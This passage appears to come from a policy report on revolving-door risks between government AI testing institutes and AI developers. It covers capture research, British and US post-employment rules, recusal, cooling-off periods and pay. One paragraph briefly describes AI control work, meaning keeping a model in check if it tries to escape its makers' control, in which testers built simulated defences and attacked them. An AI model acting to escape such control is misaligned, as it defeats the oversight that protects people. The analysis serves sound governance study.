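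Official records are too incomplete to show how often former Pentagon staff break the rules on later jobs. GAO knew of only a handful of reported violations over about a decade. But the Pentagon's Inspector General told GAO that his office did not track the number of alleged or confirmed violations, and the department does not investigate every allegation.

Even a confirmed violation may not lead to a conviction. In 2017 a product manager in the Pentagon's digital service sought a job at Amazon while working on a large cloud-computing contract. The Inspector General found that the manager had not disclosed the job negotiations and had made false statements about them. The Justice Department declined to prosecute, so the case would not appear in a count of convictions.

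Famous cases can also make corruption seem more common than it is. People remember Druyun because of the sums involved, but they rarely write about procurement officials who never sought a job at Boeing.

### Buying weapons and judging models

A procurement official decides which company gets public money. A favour to one bidder harms taxpayers or a rival bidder, and the rival has a reason to complain. Contract records let researchers compare who won and how the price changed. An AI tester produces only a judgement, so a lenient report gives the developer no money, and researchers cannot look up what a stricter tester would have written.

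The favours in defence are therefore likely to be more valuable than those in AI testing, and easier to detect afterwards, so it is risky to apply the defence results directly to AI institutes. A 0.82% rise in a contractor's share price reflects the appointee's possible influence over a very large budget, and neither institute can offer a developer anything comparable.

Influence can be valuable even where officials do not buy anything. Luechinger and Moser (2020), in *The European Commission and the revolving door*, found that share prices also rose at companies that hired former members of the European Commission. But the Commission's decisions bind companies, so it is more like a bank supervisor than a testing institute.

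Druyun gave Boeing a competitor's secrets, and a tester at an institute could do the same for an AI developer. Testers handle several developers' unreleased models, along with working attacks on their safeguards. A tester who wanted a job at one developer could tell it how a rival's next model had performed. This favour would not require a lenient report, so a researcher who studied only the strictness of the institute's findings would miss it.

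Governments' roles as buyers and judges of AI are also becoming less distinct, because some developers now supply them. For example, ARIA, the British research funder, was an Anthropic customer, and the NSA was reportedly using the company's Mythos model. The Cabinet Office, which houses the UK institute, also promotes the use of AI in the civil service.

No government purchase is publicly known to have depended on an institute's test. If officials began to use the results when choosing a supplier, a mild report could help a developer win a contract, which would give the developer more reason to win over testers. In the earlier example based on De Chiara and Schwarz's model, a developer that gained only 2 from silence could not offer a tester enough to hide evidence. If a possible contract raised that gain to 4, the largest credible premium would double to 0.56, just above the tester's cost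 of 0.5, and capture would become possible.

Rival developers would then have a stronger reason to challenge a report that seemed too favourable to a competitor, but they could do so only if the institute let them see it.

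## What interviews and surveys show about shared backgrounds

A tester who used to work for a developer may go easy on it without wanting anything in return, because the tester still thinks the way its staff do. Researchers have looked for this kind of influence in surveys of nursing-home inspectors in Australia and financial supervisors in the Netherlands. They found that time in an industry affects officials' attitudes, but found much less evidence that it affects how strictly officials do their jobs. Nobody appears to have published a similar survey of an AI testing institute.

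### Identity, status and relationships

Cultural capture is influence through shared identity, status and social ties, without any exchange of favours. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, Kwak (2014) used the idea to explain why US bank regulators so often sided with banks before the crash of 2007–2009. Many regulators seem to have sincerely believed that freer markets were good for the public, and Kwak argued that three ordinary human tendencies made that belief easier to adopt.

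People trust members of their own group. In 2010 a team setting up a new consumer protection agency visited a large financial company. An executive there introduced himself to someone he thought was on the team. "No, I'm one of you," the person replied, and explained that they worked for the company's regulator.

People also defer to those they look up to. Before the crash, regulators had to decide whether banks could use new statistical models to calculate how much capital they needed. The old rules treated every mortgage as half as risky as every commercial loan, which was widely known to be wrong. The new models had little practical testing, but famous economists supported the theory behind them. A regulator who couldn't follow the mathematics had to go by the economists' reputation.

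Finally, it is hard to be harsh with people one sees all the time. According to one agency employee, almost all the government's offshore oil platform inspectors in Lake Charles, Louisiana, had worked for oil companies on the same platforms. They had grown up in the same towns as the oil workers, and some were lifelong friends.

Experiments have found each tendency in isolation. Swiss army officers in training trusted members of their own platoon more than others, even though the army had assigned them to platoons at random. In another experiment, players offered more money to people who had received a star after a trivia quiz, although the researchers had in effect awarded the stars at random. These results make cultural capture plausible, but doing someone a small favour in a game is very different from softening a report on a dangerous product.

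Cultural capture should last longer than bought loyalty, because an official who sides with a company for money would switch sides for a better offer, while one who feels like a member of the industry would not. The two can also reinforce each other. Officials who hope for an industry job will feel more comfortable being lenient if they have persuaded themselves that the industry is good for everyone.

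Kwak expected the effect to be strongest in industries that have high status and a social purpose, are technically complex, and employ people who resemble their regulators and know many of them. Frontier AI fits this description very well. But Kwak also noted that staff at the US Environmental Protection Agency usually join to protect the environment and so don't identify with polluters. Many people join AI institutes because they worry about AI, so institute staff could come to identify with developers or, like the agency's staff, could not.

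The theory is hard to test with official records. Kwak (2016) conceded in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* that every regulatory decision has several possible causes and that hardly any data exist on social ties, such as whose children go to school together.

### Nursing-home inspectors in Australia

Makkai and Braithwaite (1992), in *In and Out of the Revolving Door*, studied the attitudes of Australian nursing-home inspectors and found three forms of capture. Some inspectors identified with the industry, some sympathised with homes' problems in meeting the standards, and some were not tough about enforcement. An inspector could show one of these attitudes without the others.

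Inspectors who had been senior managers in the industry tended to have less tough attitudes to enforcement. Hoping for a future job in the industry predicted the other two attitudes, but having had one did not. Wanting to work for nursing homes may have led inspectors to adopt the homes' point of view, or inspectors who already shared that view may have been more likely to want to work there.

The most important result is that neither the inspectors' attitudes nor their careers did much to explain how tough they were in practice. An inspector who sympathised with a home might still report its failings, because the standards required it or because colleagues would notice the omission. Similarly, a tester who is fond of OpenAI may still report that its safeguards failed.

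AI testers have more freedom than nursing-home inspectors, though, because they often have to decide what to look for instead of starting with a list of standards. Attitudes could therefore matter more at an AI institute than they did in the nursing homes.

Makkai and Braithwaite also found that the tougher inspectors were more likely to leave, so an agency can become softer even if none of its staff change their minds. Suppose an agency always hires equal numbers of tough and soft inspectors, but loses 20% of the tough ones and 10% of the soft ones each year. Tough inspectors will eventually make up only a third of its staff. The tougher SEC lawyers who left for specialist law firms may have had the same effect on their agency.

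### Former bankers as supervisors in the Netherlands

About half of Dutch financial supervisors come from the financial industry, according to *I Just Cannot Get You Out of My Head* (Veltrop and de Haan, 2014). The study used anonymous questionnaires from 254 supervisors at the central bank, which monitors the financial health of banks, insurers and pension funds, and the Authority for the Financial Markets, which polices how financial companies behave.

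The supervisors rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with a series of statements. To measure how far supervisors identified with the financial sector, the researchers asked whether criticism of it felt "like a personal insult", and whether they usually said "we" rather than "they" when talking about it. Other statements measured their attachment to their profession as supervisors. To measure performance, the researchers asked the supervisors how their boss would rate them on statements such as "adequately completes assigned duties".

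On average, the supervisors scored 3.2 for identification with the financial sector, below the midpoint of 4, and 4.5 for identification with their profession. Those who had spent longer in finance identified with the sector more, but the correlation was only 0.17, so time in finance accounted for about 3% of the variation in how strongly they identified with it.

Supervisors who had been in the job longer identified slightly more with the financial sector, after the researchers allowed for other differences. By contrast, oversight by the SEC staff who reviewed the accounts of their former firms' clients was weaker at first but improved with time. Supervisors may grow closer to bankers by dealing with them, or those who dislike bankers may leave.

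Supervisors who identified more with the sector reported slightly worse performance, but the effect depended on how strongly they felt about their profession. The estimates amount to

effect of identifying with the sector = −0.20 + 0.17 × P

where P is a supervisor's attachment to the profession, in standard deviations above or below the average. The effect is the change in performance, also in standard deviations, when identification with the sector rises by one standard deviation. If P is −1, the effect is −0.37. If P is +1, it is −0.03, or practically nothing. Supervisors could apparently feel at home in the financial world without any harm to their work, as long as they also felt strongly that they were supervisors.

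An earlier career in finance had a much smaller effect. An extra 6.4 years in the sector was associated, through identification, with performance 0.03 standard deviations lower. The researchers found no significant direct link between years in finance and performance.

Veltrop and de Haan interpreted the lower performance as a sign of leniency but did not measure it. A supervisor who expects a poor rating may be soft on banks or may just be late with paperwork. If a whole institution had become lenient, a lenient supervisor's boss might be satisfied. The self-ratings also correlated only weakly (0.17) with the supervisors' formal yearly evaluations.

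The study didn't cover the supervisors' hopes of returning to finance, which the Australian results suggest could matter more than their past work. Those hopes may explain some of the identification that the study attributed to their earlier jobs.

### Expert opinion on AI companies' influence

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts about how industry might capture AI policy in the United States. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting (influence over which issues policymakers discuss), and seven mentioned cultural capture through status. The movement of staff was not among the six channels the experts named most often.

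These numbers reflect what experts were worried about, not how often each kind of influence occurs. The experts were discussing AI policy in general, when the US center had barely started work and had no testing record to judge. They might give different answers now that Elizabeth Kelly and Matt Clifford have joined Anthropic. Still, their main worry applies directly to the institutes, because deciding which risks to test is a form of agenda-setting.

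People who know an industry well can also disagree about whether capture exists at all. The CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers, asked finance professionals and former regulators in North America, Britain and Asia, and they disagreed.

More recent research on AI has used documents instead of interviews. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) warned of AI companies' growing influence over the rule of law. Birhane and colleagues searched news articles about major AI events and identified 27 patterns of corporate capture, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. News articles are a reasonable source on lobbying, but a poor one on private sympathies because journalists rarely see them.

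*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 public comments on 40 possible US regulations and requests for information about AI. Businesses supplied less evidence than other groups in comments of the same length. This is evidence against the idea that companies overwhelm officials with technical material, but it doesn't cover what company staff tell officials in meetings or over dinner.

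### A small world of organisations and funders

People who work on AI safety in companies, governments and nonprofits often know one another. Some met at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research nonprofit that began at the University of Oxford. Its founder, Allan Dafoe, moved to DeepMind. Jade Leung worked at GovAI before joining OpenAI and then the UK institute. GovAI also lent a staff member to the British department that then housed the institute.

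Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center similarly links companies and outside evaluators. Its testing team examined early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, and in 2023 began working with the UK institute's forerunner. The team then became METR, under Beth Barnes, who had also worked at OpenAI. After its testing accident in 2026, the UK institute asked METR for an independent review. METR is independent of the institute in law and management, but its staff may well share many of the institute's assumptions.

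These organisations also share funders. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, has supported GovAI, the Alignment Research Center and the mentoring scheme MATS. In 2017 it awarded OpenAI $30 million. Dustin Moskovitz, one of its two main donors, was an early investor in Anthropic. A funder with a stake in a developer doesn't necessarily want lenient tests, and Open Philanthropy supported work on AI risk years before most governments took an interest. But if one funder supports much of a field, researchers whose ideas it finds unconvincing may struggle to get started.

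People in this network can share funders and friends and still disagree. They argue in public about whether developers should build more powerful models at all. Some take jobs at Anthropic, which others in the network think nobody should do.

### The objections to Christiano's appointment

In March 2024, before the Commerce Department announced Christiano's appointment, the news site VentureBeat reported that staff and scientists at NIST had threatened to resign over it. VentureBeat cited at least two anonymous sources, whom it described as having direct knowledge of the situation. These accounts can establish that some people were angry, but not how many. It is also unclear whether anyone resigned.

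According to VentureBeat, the staff feared that Christiano's association with effective altruism would compromise the institute's objectivity. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible, and many of its members believe that AI could cause human extinction.

They feared that Christiano belonged to a group with strong beliefs about which dangers matter, and that those beliefs would influence an agency that prides itself on neutral measurement. Someone with such beliefs could be very strict about a model that might help make a biological weapon, while paying little attention to one that gives bad medical advice. Their objection was therefore almost the opposite of the usual complaint about the revolving door, which would have been that he was too friendly to OpenAI.

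### Narrower tests or harder ones

Shared backgrounds could make an institute test too few kinds of risk. Geoffrey Irving gave an example from his own career in *Reflections on AISI*. When he left DeepMind, he believed most of the safety research he cared about was best done inside a developer, where researchers have the fullest access to the newest models. He later called this "a bad take". Some research does go more smoothly inside a company, but he thought this made it easy to conclude that such research was the most important kind. He blamed cultural preferences and "a dose of groupthink" for companies' narrow range of safety strategies.

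Irving was writing about research rather than tests, and he did not suggest that anyone at the institute was lenient. But a tester with the same blinders could overlook a risk in good faith because nobody at the developer had ever treated it as important. Irving also praised the institute for being "so uniformly filled with people taking AI seriously", but colleagues who agree are less likely to notice what they have all missed.

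In 2011, for example, part of the skin of a Southwest Airlines plane tore open in flight, forcing an emergency landing. Reiss (2012), in *The Benefits of Capture*, recounts that the regulator, the airline and the manufacturer had all believed that this part did not need checking at the plane's age, so nobody had looked for cracks. Reiss considered this an honest mistake rather than capture, but a regulator that shares a company's assumptions can miss the same fault as one that does the company a favour.

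Something similar may have happened before the UK institute's accident, because people from developers, institutes and nonprofits had apparently all become used to giving agents internet access during tests.

Shared networks may instead bring in people who are worried about the companies' products and therefore press the companies harder. Irving's account of the institute's work on AI control also counts against the idea that the institute only follows developers. AI control means keeping a model in check even if it tries to escape its makers' control. When that work began, no developer had such defences in place, so the institute's researchers had to build simulated defences and then attack them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since introduced monitoring systems of this kind.

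Closeness can also give an overseer information it would not otherwise get. Since 1975, the Federal Aviation Administration has promised not to punish US airlines and their staff when they report safety problems to it. Reiss cites a scholar who put the total at about 900,000 reports. The regulator learned about problems it could hardly have discovered alone, though a critic could call this capture because airlines escape penalties. Reiss could not show that the reports had caused the fall in fatal accidents.

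Close relationships also caused problems at the same agency. An inspector apparently warned in 2003 about cracks in Southwest's planes, but the agency did nothing because a senior maintenance inspector had close ties to the airline's management. Agency staff also told Southwest about inspections in advance. The agency's good and bad relationships with airlines were probably hard to tell apart without examining the planes.

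To find out whether an institute's tests are too narrow, a researcher could ask a panel of biologists, security officials and consumer advocates to list serious AI risks without seeing what anyone already tests. Suppose the panel lists 40 risks, and the developers' own safety policies cover ten of them. If the institute tests 12 of the 40 and chose them without regard to those policies, we would expect

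12 × 10 ÷ 40 = 3

of its choices to be among the developers' ten. If nine of them are, the institute sees the risks much as the developers do. They could both be right, so the researcher would also have to follow all 40 risks for some years and see which ones led to real harm.

Whether the institute tests more rigorously than the developer is a separate question. A researcher could compare the flaws its testers found in a model with those the developer's own testers had found in the same version. If the institute regularly broke safeguards that the developer had thought were sound, that would suggest that its staff were testing more rigorously, or at least were more skilful. An institute could do well on this comparison and badly on the first by testing the developers' own list of risks more thoroughly than the developers do.

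An institute could also find out whether people arrive with their views or acquire them at work by giving recruits a version of the Dutch questionnaire on their first day and again two years later. If recruits from developers began to say "they" instead of "we" about their old employer, the institute's culture would be replacing the company's. If testers who had never worked for a developer began to say "we" about developers, influence would be spreading through daily contact, and hiring fewer people from developers would not stop it. Researchers would need to compare the answers with the testers' decisions, because the Australian inspectors' attitudes revealed so little about how they enforced the rules.

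## Which safeguards exist and whether they work

A tester can legally resign from the US center on a Friday and start work at Anthropic on Monday. A British tester may need permission first, but one British AI official was allowed to join Anthropic the day after leaving government. The rules in both countries mostly limit what former officials may say to the government. They do less to stop testers from being lenient toward a possible employer while still in government.

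### Britain's rules on leaving government

Ministers and civil servants who want an outside job must follow the Business Appointment Rules, which date from 1975. The rules are meant to stop employers from rewarding past favours with jobs, and to prevent the misuse of confidential information and government contacts (Allott, 2026, *Cabinet Office 'should explore sanctions' for breaches of Business Appointment Rules*). They apply to senior civil servants for two years after they leave, and generally to lower grades for one year (Cabinet Office, *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants*). The government can attach conditions to a job or make the person wait before starting it.

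Until October 2025 an independent body, the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA), advised on the jobs that former ministers and the most senior officials took after leaving government. Its former chair, Eric Pickles, told MPs that it was "dead in the water, next to useless, utterly pointless" (Markson, *Revolving-doors shakeup*, 2025). The government closed it on 13 October and divided its work. Former ministers now apply to Sir Laurie Magnus, the adviser on ministerial standards. The Civil Service Commission advises on officials at director general level and above (Civil Service Commission, *Advising on exits*, 2025). In March 2026, for example, it advised on a former government chief digital officer who wanted to join the advisory board of an AI trade body (Civil Service Commission, *Advice Letter Michael Potter Advisory Board Member UKAI*, 2026).

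The government also set up an Ethics and Integrity Commission, but it cannot open investigations or take complaints, as the minister Thomas-Symonds (2025) told Parliament.

### The letters on Sunak and Booth-Smith

Two of ACOBA's last letters concerned Rishi Sunak and Liam Booth-Smith, who were joining Anthropic. Neither had worked at the UK institute, but Sunak had announced its creation while he was prime minister, and Booth-Smith had been his chief of staff.

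Booth-Smith had applied for an advertised, full-time job in external affairs. ACOBA's *Business Appointment Application* (2025) on that job, written in May, found little risk that it was a reward for past favours, because he had made no decisions specific to Anthropic. He had attended one meeting with its chief executive, in May 2023, and told the committee he had not spoken. The committee also thought eleven months and a change of government had made his inside knowledge less useful. It was more concerned about his influence, because Anthropic wanted to promote its services across the British government.

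The committee set six conditions. Booth-Smith could not use confidential information from his time in government. For two years after leaving office, he could not lobby the government, advise on bids for its contracts, work on policies he had helped develop, or use his official contacts abroad and in other organisations to win business. He also could not deal with the UK government on Anthropic's behalf, except to respond if the government contacted him first.

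Sunak took a part-time post as a senior adviser and said he would give the pay to charity. ACOBA's *Business Appointment Application* on Sunak (September 2025) noted that he had led policies affecting the whole AI industry but had made no decisions specific to Anthropic. The committee set five conditions, most of them similar to Booth-Smith's. One limited him to advice on strategy, the world economy and geopolitics, and another barred him from initiating contact with the government on the company's behalf.

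The two years ran from the day each man left office, not from when he joined Anthropic. Sunak had been out of office for 14 months when ACOBA wrote to him, so most of his restrictions had about ten months left. By autumn 2026 the only condition still in force for either man was the ban on using confidential information, which has no end date.

ACOBA could not punish anyone who ignored its advice. It relied on the codes of conduct for ministers and officials, on each man's sense of responsibility, and on Anthropic's written promise to comply. The rules define lobbying as communication meant to influence a government decision, "wherever it takes place", but a breach at a private dinner, for example, would be hard to detect because only the people present would know about it.

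The government has since tried to use severance pay as a sanction for former ministers, but it cannot make them repay the money without new legislation, according to the Institute for Government. In July 2026 the Ethics and Integrity Commission found that the rules still lacked meaningful sanctions. Allott reported that legal experts had concluded the rules would be enforceable only if the government introduced criminal penalties. The commission suggested exploring penalties for employers too and publishing a register of serious breaches, but warned that a harsher system could deter talented people from joining government.

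Sunak and Booth-Smith faced a separate ban on paid lobbying because Sunak sits in the House of Commons and Booth-Smith in the House of Lords. Parliament can suspend members who break its rules, but that penalty doesn't apply to former testers, who don't hold seats.

Sunak and Booth-Smith passed ACOBA's test on past favours because neither had made a decision specifically about Anthropic. A tester who had spent a year looking for weaknesses in Claude would have made many such decisions, and the committee would have had to ask whether those decisions were lenient. An outsider could not judge that without the institute's records.

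### Rulings on less senior officials

Departments handle the vast majority of applications themselves. Until July 2026, institute staff below the top ranks would have applied to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). They now presumably apply to the Cabinet Office, which would mean that the department that writes the rules and houses the institute also decides how those rules apply to its testers. DSIT published summaries only for deputy directors, directors and their equivalents, so a ruling on an ordinary red-teamer would not appear.

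The published rulings include two officials who joined Anthropic in 2025. DSIT did not list either as a member of the institute, but their cases show how the department treated people moving to a frontier developer. James Lowe, head of AI engineering, left on 1 December and joined Anthropic's technical staff the next day. The department told him to stay out of commercial discussions that might involve Anthropic before he left, and not to use confidential information afterwards. It did not impose a waiting period or a lobbying ban.

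By contrast, DSIT (2026) banned a communications director from lobbying for a year after she left for the England and Wales Cricket Board. The difference may be sensible, because an engineer has less reason to talk to ministers than a communications director does. But a tester would also move into technical work, so Lowe's conditions are probably the best guide to what a tester could expect.

Daisy McGregor, a deputy director for international AI policy, joined Anthropic's external affairs team in March 2025, 18 days after leaving the UK government. She could not contact the government at all for three months, or lobby it for policies or contracts that would particularly benefit Anthropic for a year. However, the department made exceptions for all work on the cooperation agreement that the government and Anthropic had signed two weeks before she left, and for anything else where their interests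 were "aligned". According to ACOBA, that agreement covers Anthropic's work with the UK institute on evaluating models.

Such exceptions are normal. The Civil Service Commission (2025) can also relax a lobbying ban for contact that is an integral part of an employer's ordinary business. If a developer provides its models to the government for testing, much of its contact with the institute could qualify.

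Much of the wording is standard text. In one ruling, on an official who left for a university association, the department published a lobbying ban lasting "6 months/one year" and left in the placeholder for the employer's name. In April 2026 the Civil Service Commission began its first audit of how departments handle these cases (Markson, 2026, *Civil Service Commission launches review of revolving-doors rules*).

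### American criminal law

The main American law on leaving government, section 207 of title 18 of the US Code, is narrower than the British rules but has real penalties. *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) describes its restrictions and penalties. Former officials may never contact their old agency for a new employer about a specific matter they worked on personally. If they were officially responsible for the matter in their last year but did not work on it, the ban lasts two years. Senior officials also may not contact their old agency for someone else about any matter for one year. A violation can bring up to a year in prison, or up to five years if it was deliberate, as well as a civil penalty.

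These safeguards don't prevent a former official from taking a job at a developer or advising it behind the scenes. A former tester at the US center could tell Anthropic how the center attacks models and which safeguards it finds hardest to break, provided the advice did not reveal confidential information. That could make Anthropic's models safer, or only better at passing the center's tests.

The one-year ban applies only to people whose base salary meets a threshold, and most of the center's testers may earn less than that. In 2021, the threshold was $172,400. The top of the government's standard pay scale was at least $23,000 lower, so the ban would cover only staff on a higher scale.

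It probably did cover Elizabeth Kelly, the center's first director. If so, she could not contact the center on Anthropic's behalf until February 2026, a year after she left. The permanent ban should prevent her from representing Anthropic in discussions about the testing agreement it signed with the center when she was director. But the center has since renegotiated that agreement, and lawyers could disagree about whether the new version counts as the same matter.

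Section 208 makes it a crime for a serving official to take part in a matter that would affect the financial interests of the official, a spouse or minor child, or an organization where the official is a director or employee. It also applies once the official starts negotiating for a job with a company that the matter affects, so a tester in job talks with OpenAI has to stop testing its models. The Open Casebook's *Revolving Doors* describes federal ethics law as an attempt to "regulate what it cannot prohibit", the pull of private employment. Section 208 does not cover a tester who only hopes for an offer. The patent examiners' leniency towards firms near their future employers suggests that such hopes can affect officials' decisions before negotiations start.

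Under a separate impartiality regulation, 5 CFR 2635.502, officials should normally stay out of a matter involving a company they worked for within the past year if a reasonable person would doubt their impartiality. Their agency can still let them take part if its need for them outweighs that doubt. A recruit from OpenAI could therefore test OpenAI's models after one year, or sooner with permission. The effect of old ties faded with time among the SEC staff who reviewed their former accounting firms' clients, so a limited period makes sense. However, no study shows that one year is long enough for AI testers.

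Presidents can add limits by executive order, as Donald Trump did in his first term, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Branch Service and the “Revolving Door” in Cabinet Departments*. That order covered certain appointees, so it would be more likely to affect the center's director than its technical staff.

### Disclosure and divestment

Disclosure makes leniency riskier, but it does not remove any incentive to be lenient. A colleague or journalist who knows that a tester owns shares in Anthropic will read a mild report on Claude more carefully. Disclosure costs little money, but it reduces testers' privacy and may deter people with complicated investments from taking government jobs.

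It is unclear whether either institute publishes its own conflict-of-interest policy or a list of its staff's financial holdings. In the United States, senior officials' financial disclosures are public, but most lower-ranking staff who have to report their holdings do so confidentially. In Britain, the Ethics and Integrity Commission asked the Cabinet Office to make officials' declared interests easier to find and understand.

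Without naming anyone, an institute could state alongside each report how many of the testers had worked for the developer in the past three years, how many still held shares in it, and how many had since left to join it. The last figure would need updating after publication. The institute should collect it from its former staff rather than from the developer, since GAO found that defence contractors' records missed about half of the former officials they employed.

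Selling shares in a developer removes the incentive they create, so a tester who hopes to win a job by showing skill no longer has a competing reason to be lenient. But selling does not affect the tester's friendships at the company or hope of returning to it.

Selling shares can be very expensive for the recruit. Ian Hogarth sold an early stake in Anthropic that would later have been worth far more, and Collin Burns reportedly gave up Anthropic stock for a post he lost within days. An institute that insists on an immediate sale will lose some candidates. It could instead let recruits keep their shares for a while and stay out of any test that affects those shares, but they may then have little to do.

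### Recusal in a field of five developers

A judge with shares in one company can still hear cases about thousands of others, but the US center deals with only five developers.

Suppose the center carries out 40 evaluations in a year, eight for each developer, and has one red team whose members plan tests and write reports together. If the whole team must stand aside whenever one member has ties to the developer, a team with recruits from OpenAI and Anthropic can do

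40 − 8 − 8 = 24 evaluations

A third recruit, from Google DeepMind, leaves 16 evaluations. The result is worse if the developers with the most advanced models submit more models. The right-hand column below shows this case, with 12 evaluations each for OpenAI and Anthropic, ten for Google DeepMind, and three each for Microsoft and xAI. All these numbers are invented.

| Where the team's recruits came from | Evaluations still open, equal shares | Evaluations still open, unequal shares |
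|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 32 | 28 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 24 | 16 |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | 16 | 6 |

The center would lose much less if only the person with the tie stood aside. A team of six has 6 × 40 = 240 places to fill. If the team includes one recruit from each of those three developers, recusal under the unequal shares would leave 12 + 10 + 12 = 34 places empty, or 14%. Every evaluation would still have at least five people.

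However, recusal would keep each recruit from working on the models they know best. Someone who wrote safety cases at OpenAI is most useful when OpenAI submits one, so recusal removes much of the expertise that justified hiring from developers. The five remaining team members may also be more lenient with a colleague's old friends, or informally ask the colleague what to look for.

Competition between developers also makes recusal difficult. A recruit who still owns shares in OpenAI could gain from a harsh report on Claude, so a thorough recusal would have to cover OpenAI's competitors too, leaving the recruit no evaluations to work on. Paul Christiano's recusal goes this far, which is workable for one adviser but not for a whole team.

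Recusing individuals for a limited time seems the most practical form of recusal. Under the American one-year rule, a recruit who stays for two years cannot work on the former employer's models for at most half of that time. A time limit does not resolve the conflict created by owning shares in the former employer, which lasts until the recruit sells them.

### What cooling-off periods change

A cooling-off period makes a former official's contacts and information less valuable by the time an employer can use them. Details of an unreleased AI model may be useless to a rival after a few months, but friendships with former colleagues last longer. *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* found that companies were more likely to win government contracts after appointing officials who had left within the past two years, which suggests that a ban of a few months would be too short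 for contacts to lose their value.

It is harder to tell whether such bans also change behaviour in office. Kalmenovitz and colleagues studied almost 22 million yearly payroll records of US federal employees from 2004 to 2021. If officials didn't care about the one-year ban, their salaries would be spread smoothly around the pay threshold above which it applies. In 33 of 166 agencies, an unusual number of people earned just less than the threshold. The researchers estimated that about half of the relevant staff in those agencies were willing to give up about $6,400 a year in pay to avoid the ban.

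Pay scales are unlikely to explain the pattern. Repeating the calculation at a false threshold $20,000 lower produced it at only two agencies. The SEC was exempt from the ban until 2014, and the pattern appeared there only after the exemption ended.

That change at the SEC also let the researchers test whether the ban made lawyers stricter. They compared lawyers who earned up to $5,000 above the threshold with those who earned up to $5,000 below it. Before 2014, the two groups brought similar numbers of cases. Afterwards, the lawyers who faced a ban became more active than the others and brought more fraud cases and more cases that the defendants contested. The ban seems to have made them stricter by making industry jobs less attractive.

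The main weakness is that lawyers could partly choose their group. The share earning less than the threshold rose from 64% to 94% after the change, so the few who stayed above it may have been those least interested in industry jobs. The result also seems to conflict with deHaan and colleagues' finding that SEC lawyers who left for specialist firms had been tougher than their peers. Both could be true if industry hires the best lawyers but the hope of a job makes each lawyer somewhat more lenient than they would otherwise be.

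*What Do Revolving-Door Laws Do?* (Law and Long, 2012) compares electricity prices, which state commissioners help to set, between states that had restricted officials' later jobs and states that had not yet done so. This comparison was possible because many states passed such laws in different years between 1960 and 1996. The laws covered state employees in general, so states probably did not pass them in response to high electricity prices.

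Prices for industrial customers were 5–9% lower in the first four years after a law took effect, but then the difference disappeared. Prices for homes and shops did not change significantly. Law and Long suggested that the commissioners could not hold prices down for long while costs were rising, and that the utilities may have found other ways to influence them. Similarly, an AI developer that could no longer hire testers could still influence a testing institute by withholding its next model.

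The researchers also traced 97 commissioners who left office between 1994 and 2005. Those barred by law from working on their old cases had served about three years less than the others and were about 40 percentage points less likely to take a private-sector job. An earlier paper, *Revolving door laws and state public utility commissioners* (Law and Long, 2011), found that commissioners under such laws had less expertise. The samples are small, and states with and without the laws may differ in other ways.

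*Revolving Door Laws and Political Selection* (Fisman, Leder-Luis and colleagues, 2026) found that cooling-off laws cut the share of state legislators who became lobbyists within a year of leaving office from about 6% to 2%. But about 15% fewer new candidates ran for office, with the sharpest declines among moderates and independents, and sitting legislators were more likely to seek another term.

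The kind of ban may explain why legislators stayed longer while commissioners left sooner. A legislator's waiting period is the same after two years in office as after ten, but a commissioner who cannot work on old cases after leaving is barred from more of them with each year in the job. A permanent ban on matters a tester has worked on could likewise encourage testers to leave an institute before they have worked with every developer.

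The effect on leniency depends on what the tester hopes to gain. Take the earlier example in which leniency raised the chance of a job by three percentage points. If the tester has to wait a year and so gets the extra £455,000 a year for three years instead of four, the gain from leniency falls from £54,600 to

0.03 × 3 × £455,000 = £40,950

Even with the wait, the tester still gains from being lenient. Everyone else who moves to a developer also loses £455,000, including those who were strict. If developers mainly reward skill, the wait reduces the incentive to be strict by the same proportion, a quarter. De Chiara and Schwarz's idea of restricting only those who reported no danger would avoid some of these problems, but an institute would have to decide which of its reports counted as favourable.

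Full pay during a waiting period would be fairer to testers, but it would be expensive. If a tester worked for two years and then waited one, the institute would pay three years' salary for two years of work.

Employers can also get around a ban that covers only senior people. After Congress restricted its better-paid staff in 2007, lobbying firms hired more of the staff the ban did not cover, according to research that Kalmenovitz and colleagues cite. A developer barred from hiring an institute's director for a year could still hire the people who ran the tests.

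### Higher public pay

Higher pay at an institute reduces what staff gain by moving to a developer, so it weakens an incentive to be lenient but doesn't reverse it. Unlike the other safeguards, higher pay should help recruitment.

Closing the pay gap would be expensive. On the lower of the two earlier estimates, a tester on the UK institute's top salary earns about £227,000 a year less than a developer might pay. Making up that difference for 100 testers would cost £22.7 million a year, about a third of the institute's budget. The US center could not come close on its total budget of $10 million. Developers could also respond by offering more, so the institutes might have to raise pay repeatedly.

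In the United States, a large raise could push a tester's base salary past the threshold that triggers the one-year ban on contacting the center. Some staff might refuse the raise, as officials in other agencies apparently have.

### A second reviewer without ties

A reviewer with no connection to the developer can repeat some of the tests and check the wording of the report. This makes it more likely that someone will notice leniency, whatever its cause, including when a tester sincerely thinks like the developer's staff. A ban on later jobs cannot catch that kind of leniency.

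Kalmenovitz and colleagues come closest to an estimate, using a model of federal employees' careers built from the payroll data. In their model, extending the one-year ban to two years reduced leniency by 0.5% and the number of people willing to work for the government by 0.13%. Doubling the expected penalty for leniency, for example through closer monitoring, reduced leniency by 50.2% and the number of willing workers by 4.1%. For each 1% cut in leniency, monitoring deterred about a third as many recruits as the longer ban.

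The figure of 50.2% says little about real officials, however. The model assumes that the cost of leniency rises with its square. An official in such a model chooses roughly

leniency = b / γ

where b is the benefit of being a little more lenient and γ sets how steeply the cost rises. Doubling γ halves leniency whatever the payroll data show. The small effect of a longer ban also depends on officials' ability to avoid it by staying below the salary threshold, which testers could not do if an institute applied a ban to everyone. The researchers' reasoning still holds, because officials can plan around a salary threshold more easily than around a colleague who checks their work.

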